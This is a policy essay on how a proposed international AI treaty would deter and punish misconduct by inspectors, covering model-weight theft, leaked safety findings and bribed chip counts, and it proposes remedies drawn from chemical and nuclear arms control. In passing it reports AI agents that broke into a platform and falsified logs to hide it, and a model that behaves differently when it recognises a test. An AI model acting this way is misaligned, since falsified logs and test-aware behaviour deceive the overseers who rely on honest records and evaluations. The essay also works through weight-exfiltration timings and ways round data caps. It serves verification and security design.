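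Only one clause in the draft treaty mentions misconduct by people carrying out verification. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers who used to work on banned topics, and a researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". The obvious worry is that the interviewer will try to recruit the researcher. But the draft also directs states to offer asylum to people who report violations, so an interviewer who mentioned a visa might be carrying out the treaty. The clause doesn't specify what the overseeing state may do if it objects.

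The draft gives inspectors no immunity. This is surprising, because Scher and colleagues modelled other parts of the treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention and START, which both protect inspectors from arrest. Unless governments gave the inspectors diplomatic status or signed a separate agreement, police in Texas could arrest a Chinese inspector for espionage, and police in Shanghai could do the same to an American. The draft leaves many details to annexes that nobody has written yet, and Scher and colleagues may have seen immunity as one of those details. Negotiators would be very unlikely to leave it out, because few governments would send their experts abroad without it.

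The draft also sets no penalties for inspectors, although it requires states to punish researchers who do banned work. In their commentary on confidentiality, Scher and colleagues say that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but the draft does not make leaking a crime for AI inspectors or say which country's courts would try them.

Revealing the identity of a protected whistleblower is one kind of leak that does count as a violation of the treaty. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, could then respond with measures such as sanctions or extra monitoring. These measures all target states, so they make little sense if the leaker works for the secretariat. If he is an American or Chinese inspector, his own government sits on the council and could block a response, because the council needs consensus to act. A state could also complain about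 any other abuse and would be entitled to an answer within five days, but if the answer were unsatisfactory, the matter would go to the same council.

The whistleblower clause could protect inspectors themselves. It covers public officials and anyone else who, in good faith, gives a government or the coalition credible information about a violation, and it overrides secrecy agreements. Unlike an OPCW inspector, an AI inspector whose managers were hiding evidence of a secret data centre might therefore be safe from dismissal if he took it to his own government. The clause would not protect an inspector who went to the press.

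### Evaluators and auditors in Europe and the United States

Some outsiders can already examine AI models under European and American arrangements, although none of them is a treaty inspector.

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is obeying the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

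The experts must be independent of AI developers. Everyone who helps apply the Act must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. The authorities may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Act's fines are for companies and other organisations, so it sets no penalty for an individual expert who leaks. The Commission could end the expert's contract, the company could sue, and a national prosecutor could bring charges if the leak broke that country's criminal law.

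A protocol to the EU's treaties gives the Commission's own officials functional immunity in every member state, which the Commission can waive. An outside expert on a contract is not an official and would not normally have this immunity. Either could test an American model from Brussels without entering the United States, which would then have no inspector to turn away or expel.

In the United States, the arrangements for evaluators come partly from company promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would presumably sign contracts with secrecy clauses, as most visitors to an AI company do. If an evaluator broke the contract, the company could end their access and sue them. It might also be able to remove an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked,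 unless the contract prevented this.

Illinois law requires auditors, so a company there that fell out with its auditor would presumably have to find another, whereas a company that had only promised to have audits could stop them altogether.

Neither the evaluators nor the auditors have treaty immunity, so ordinary American law applies to them. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret is punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. A prosecutor could charge an embedded evaluator with copying weights without asking an international organisation to waive immunity, and the suspect would probably be living in the United States.

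American law also protects some disclosures. A person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, is not liable under trade secrets law. An evaluator could therefore tell a regulator that a company had falsified a legally required safety report. The evaluator would have much weaker legal protection if the company was hiding something dangerous but legal.

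## Whether the sanctions would work against AI inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most likely source of rules on inspector misconduct for an AI treaty. If negotiators copied its rules, AI inspectors would work for an international secretariat and have diplomatic-type immunity. The Director-General would investigate complaints, discipline staff and decide whether to waive immunity. The three cases below are invented, and their outcomes are inferences from these rules and from what happened to other inspectors.

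### An inspector copies a model for a government

An inspector who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service would need about 2.2 hours to copy a model with a trillion weights over a link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which the link would send in 8,000 seconds.

If the United States objects to him the next morning, he remains eligible for another 30 days under the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and in that time the same link could carry the model 324 times. The ban on objections after notice of an inspection might rule out even that objection, because a resident inspector is always in the middle of an inspection. If negotiators copied that ban unchanged, resident inspectors would be impossible to remove.

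Only the company's own security staff could stop the inspector in time. If they cut him off after an hour, he would have sent 450 gigabytes, which is less than half the weights, and a copy that incomplete would probably not run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends strict identity checks on people with special access and a way to revoke that access quickly. The treaty would have to let the company lock an inspector out, or the secretariat might treat the lockout as obstruction. If nobody notices the copying, the first sign may come months later, when an intelligence service learns that another government is running the model.

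The Director-General would have to make the finding. The company cannot ask him for one, so it has to persuade a member state to make an allegation. He can suspend the inspector as soon as there is a prima facie case, perhaps the same day. The full investigation would take much longer (the OPCW's investigation of the Douma leaks took about seven months). Much of the evidence would be the company's own logs, and the inspector could say that somebody else had used his login. He could even blame an AI. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

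The inspector would be home before any finding against him, because his immunity would have stopped the Texas police from holding him. The Director-General could waive his immunity, but the government that ordered the theft would not send him back for trial. If he openly represented that government, as the inspectors who approve training runs would under the MIRI draft, the government would probably also have the power to waive his immunity.

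If the treaty copied the OPCW's exemption from liability, the secretariat would owe the company nothing for a stolen model. Congress would also have to pass a new law to give the company the special claim against the US government that chemical firms have. Even then, compensation would not undo the theft. A stolen model normally loses much of its value as better ones appear, but a treaty that banned large training runs would slow that loss and so make the theft more rewarding.

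These measures might deter an inspector who wanted to keep living or travelling in the United States, but they would do little to deter one whose government had promised him housing and a pension.

### An inspector publishes a safety finding

Another inspector reads a confidential report showing that a popular model behaves badly except when it recognises a test. His superiors think the evidence is too weak to act on, and he gives the report to a newspaper.

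Everyone would notice this leak, but proving who was responsible could be hard. The OPCW never established who had sent the Douma paper to the website. An AI secretariat might keep better records, for example by logging who opened test reports, as Scher and colleagues propose for training data. Such a log would show who had read this report, but not who had talked to a journalist.

The Director-General would again make the finding, this time about a leak that accused his own managers of ignoring a danger. He could suspend the inspector within days and dismiss him within a year, but a tribunal might take several more years to decide whether the dismissal was lawful. The inspected state could also object to the inspector, who could no longer inspect there after 30 days, whether he was right or wrong. A prosecution would need a waiver of immunity, and a Director-General should hesitate to hand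 an inspector to the courts of a state whose company the inspector had just embarrassed. The company might claim compensation for lost sales, though if the leak was accurate, its own product would have caused much of the loss.

The penalties would deter inspectors from leaking, even those who had found a serious problem. That matters more for AI than for chemicals, because people who use a model have an interest in knowing that it misbehaves, while the public seldom needs to know the temperature at which a factory runs a reaction. But a leaked report might also include the instructions that got round the model's safeguards, which criminals could use.

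The MIRI draft's whistleblower clause would help him only if he had gone to a government or the secretariat instead, and only if the report concerned a treaty violation or a serious risk of human extinction. A report that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it might qualify, but a report that it gives dangerous medical advice probably would not.

Repeating the test might repair the damage from an inspector's misconduct, but punishing the inspector would not. A second team could repeat it in days or weeks, and the secretariat could publish the result without the harmful instructions. Removing sensitive details has some precedent, since the OPCW must, if necessary, put information from inspection reports into a less sensitive form before sending it outside the secretariat and the inspected state. If the original finding was wrong, a public retest would help the company more than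 dismissing the inspector would.

### A bribed inspector certifies a false chip count

A government that has declared 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a data centre could move 2,000 of them to a secret site and pay the inspector to certify that all 10,000 are still there.

Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit on training. If 2,000 worked together as efficiently, they would reach it in about six days. By the next 90-day update of the chip register, the secret site could have trained a model with about five times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

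The inspected state has no reason to expel this inspector, because he is protecting its secret. It would rather delist his honest colleagues, although the Director-General could take repeated objections to the Executive Council. Other states could refuse to admit him to their own sites but could not remove him from this one. But if the data centre's owner had bribed him without the government's knowledge, the government would be a victim too, and its police would be well placed to trace the money.

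Someone other than the inspector has to notice the missing chips, perhaps a colleague, a driver who moved them or a foreign intelligence service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways of checking a country's AI activity, including network taps, power sensors, interviews and whistleblower programmes. A false count would have to go undetected by all those in use at the site. But many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

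The rules for making a finding also have a gap. The OPCW must investigate when a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, but this duty does not cover an inspector who certifies a false number without revealing a secret. An AI treaty that copied this rule would need to extend it to bribery and false reports, or the Director-General could decline to investigate them.

A second team could recount the chips without any finding of misconduct against the first. It could pick 20 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a fifth of the chips were missing, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that all 20 were present. If just 100 were missing, the team would have to check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that any were gone, but 100 H100s would need nearly four months to reach the limit. The method works only if the inspectors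 choose the numbers themselves and the host has not put copied numbers on other chips.

The recount might take a day and would show that the certificate was false. But the inspector could say he had miscounted, and under the case law of the ILO Administrative Tribunal his employer would have to prove the bribe beyond reasonable doubt. The proof might be in bank records that the inspected state would not hand over. The Director-General could still recall him immediately, which is the only quick way to remove him. The other parties would then want a recount at every site he had certified, and they would still have to find the 2,000 chips.

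### Whether to copy the old rules

The table gives a judgement on each measure in the three cases.

| Measure | Copied model | Published finding | False chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Prevents a second theft, too late for the first | Removes the inspector, right or wrong | The inspected state wants him to stay |
| Recall or suspension | Removes him quickly if the Director-General acts | Quick, but may look like retaliation | The best way to remove him |
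| Expulsion | Fast, but the chemical weapons rules give no right to it | Same, and easy to abuse | The inspected state has no reason to do it |
| Discipline | Means little to a spy who goes home | Deters leaks, including justified ones | Deters if someone can prove the bribe |
| Waiver and prosecution | Deters only if he stays within reach | Suitable only for a very harmful leak | Needs a court outside the inspected state |
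| Compensation | May repay the company but cannot recover the model | Hard to justify if the finding was true | No loss that a court could easily measure |

There is still a good case for copying the old rules. Chemical inspectors have worked in private factories full of trade secrets since 1997, so the problem has a precedent. Governments would probably refuse to admit AI inspectors without a right to reject individuals, and the inspectors would refuse to go without immunity. Writing new rules would also be slow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until more than a decade after its founding.

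The first objection is that AI secrets are unusually easy to steal in full. A copied model works as soon as somebody loads it onto suitable chips, whereas an OPCW inspector who memorises a chemical process still has to help somebody build a factory. Inspectors would also learn things without copying anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that they could gather details of a data centre's hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems. A chip inspector can hardly avoid seeing some of this while doing his job properly.

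Private ownership causes a different problem, because a company whose model is stolen has no rights of its own under the treaty. If an American company kept its model in a Norwegian data centre, only Norway could object to the inspector. The US government could make an allegation but might stay quiet to save the agreement. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that Dario Amodei has proposed evaluators with the same access as employees, so companies may soon get some practice at supervising outsiders. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

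Qualified inspectors are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments have not hired many of them. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the main American testing agency's budget at $15 million a year and the British institute's at nearly $90 million, and say that China has no specialised equivalent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the concern that excluding experts with conflicts of interest would leave too few auditors. It proposes managing these conflicts with public registers and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

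The sanctions are weaker when qualified inspectors are scarce. The secretariat may struggle to replace an inspector who is delisted, as the IAEA found when Iran removed a few of the agency's enrichment specialists. Dismissal is also not much of a threat to someone whom an AI company would hire at a higher salary. But these problems apply mostly to the inspectors who read training code and test models. A careful technician can check serial numbers, so the chip inspectorate should be able to discipline its staff strictly.

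The arms control rules seem worth copying for removing inspectors, with a faster procedure for objections. They do very little to protect model weights. In the bribery case, the inspected state will not use its own powers to remove the inspector, so the decision is left to the Director-General.

### Changes that might help

Some remedies come from existing treaties and others from proposals for AI. In the table, "inference" marks an idea that is new or adapted from older practice and is not in the MIRI draft.

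| Remedy | Arms inspectors | AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Tried | Proposed |
| Analysis on site | Tried | Proposed |
| Mixed-nationality teams | Tried | Proposed |
| Independent investigating panel | The OPCW has a commission but has apparently never used it to decide a case | Inference |
| Waiver agreed in advance | Apparently never tried | Inference |
| Bonds or insurance | Carnahan proposed cost-sharing in 1991 | Inference |
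| Substitutes during a dispute | Tried with mixed results | Inference |

**Limited access.** Under the OPCW's rules, a state may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Agreements on individual facilities set out where inspectors may go and how to store confidential information on site. For AI, the most useful limit is on the data that can leave the building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data so that stealing a model would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. For the model in Texas, a cap of about 250 kilobits per second would increase the copying time from 2.2 hours to a year.

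The same cap would let out only about ten pages of plain text per second, far too little for a popular chatbot. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a way around this limit. Text compresses much better than weights do, and the strongest model could send very short answers to a weaker model outside the barrier, and the weaker model would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic already limits outbound data, so companies can do this without waiting for a treaty.

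A cap on network traffic would not stop an inspector from carrying data out on a drive. The MIRI draft bans removing storage devices, but the ban would be hard to enforce because guards could not forcibly search an inspector with diplomatic-type immunity. The treaty could require inspectors to agree, before they enter, to be scanned for electronics when they leave, while still protecting their papers. Limiting access also has a drawback in the bribery case, because the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter to national security, and a government might well hide something at such a site.

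Chemical inspectors analyse samples at the plant where possible, using their own approved equipment, and the host may watch. AI inspectors could likewise test a model inside the data centre and take away only the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses sealed environments on the chips, which would run only code that both sides had approved and would keep each side's secrets from the other. It warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Another option is a small cluster guarded by both sides, which would still have to be built.

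The testing equipment would also be a target for tampering, so a host might fear a hidden transmitter and an inspector might fear a rigged result. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests developing such tools openly and paying rewards to people who find flaws. This would take time and would show potential attackers how the tools work.

**Mixed-nationality teams.** The MIRI draft pairs an American and a Chinese inspector for training runs. Doing the same for chip counts would make bribery harder. If one inspector in twenty would take a bribe, two inspectors picked at random would both take it only once in 400 times. They would have to count separately, or the honest one might just sign the other's figures. An American inspector would also have a strong reason to watch a Chinese colleague near an American model. The two would have less reason to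 watch each other in Brazil, where both governments might want the same secret. Pairs need twice as many inspectors, and each extra inspector is another person who could leak.

**An independent investigating panel.** The Director-General should not be the only person who can investigate a leak about his own managers. A panel of judges and engineers could take such cases, with perhaps ten days to decide on a suspension and 90 days to make a finding. It should have the power to order a recount or a retest, and to reinstate an inspector whom a state had removed on a false charge. To be more useful than the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, it should also make binding decisions and take cases directly from companies and accused inspectors. However, its members would need to see very sensitive evidence, and intelligence services might refuse to show them any.

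The treaty could waive immunity in advance for copying a model or taking a bribe. Nobody would then have to argue over whether the theft was an official act, and prosecutors would not have to wait for a Director-General to waive immunity. But a hostile government could invent a charge and arrest an honest inspector. It would be safer if the waiver applied only after the panel had found good evidence, and if the trial took place in a country the parties had chosen beforehand. In 1995 the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW noted the importance of "credible and reliable sanctions" for serious breaches but left the choice of court for later. An advance waiver would not bring back a spy who had already gone home, and it might deter good candidates from a job that is already hard to fill.

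**Bonds or insurance.** Each government that nominated inspectors could deposit a bond, which the panel could use to pay the victim of a proven theft. A company would not have to sue a foreign state, and the government would lose money even if it never admitted ordering the theft. The bond would have to be large, because a government that forfeited 100 million dollars to get a model worth 2 billion would still come out ahead. Poorer countries could not afford large deposits, so their citizens might never become inspectors. Insurance would spread the cost. If an insurer put the chance of such a theft at one in a thousand per site each year, the basic premium would be 2 million dollars a year for each site. But nobody has the data to estimate that chance, and insurers may not want to cover theft by governments.

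An AI treaty could drop the 30-day wait for resident inspectors, because a state can't avoid inspection by removing an inspector if another takes over the same day. The inspected state could then suspend a named inspector immediately if it admitted a substitute from a list it had already accepted. This would have shut out the spy in Texas on the first morning. It would not remove the bribed inspector, so the Director-General and the panel would also need the power to suspend inspectors immediately.

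A state could abuse the rule by suspending inspectors one after another until only weak or friendly ones remained. It could also use the rule to choose inspectors by nationality, as Iraq would have done in 1997 if Butler had accepted its offer to take replacements for the Americans. The treaty could limit each state to, say, three unexplained suspensions a year and send any others to the panel. The secretariat would have to pay reserve inspectors to wait nearby, which would be expensive because so few people are qualified.

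The MIRI draft already contains a rule that would discourage governments from abusing the right to reject inspectors. If the secretariat cannot get enough assurance about how a site is using its chips, the operator must switch them off. A government that rejected every substitute inspector would therefore lose the use of its data centre, whereas Iran could delist IAEA inspectors and keep its centrifuges running. The rule would also give the secretariat dangerous power, because it could force a shutdown by proposing only inspectors whom no sensible government would accept. The panel should therefore be able to order the chips back on.
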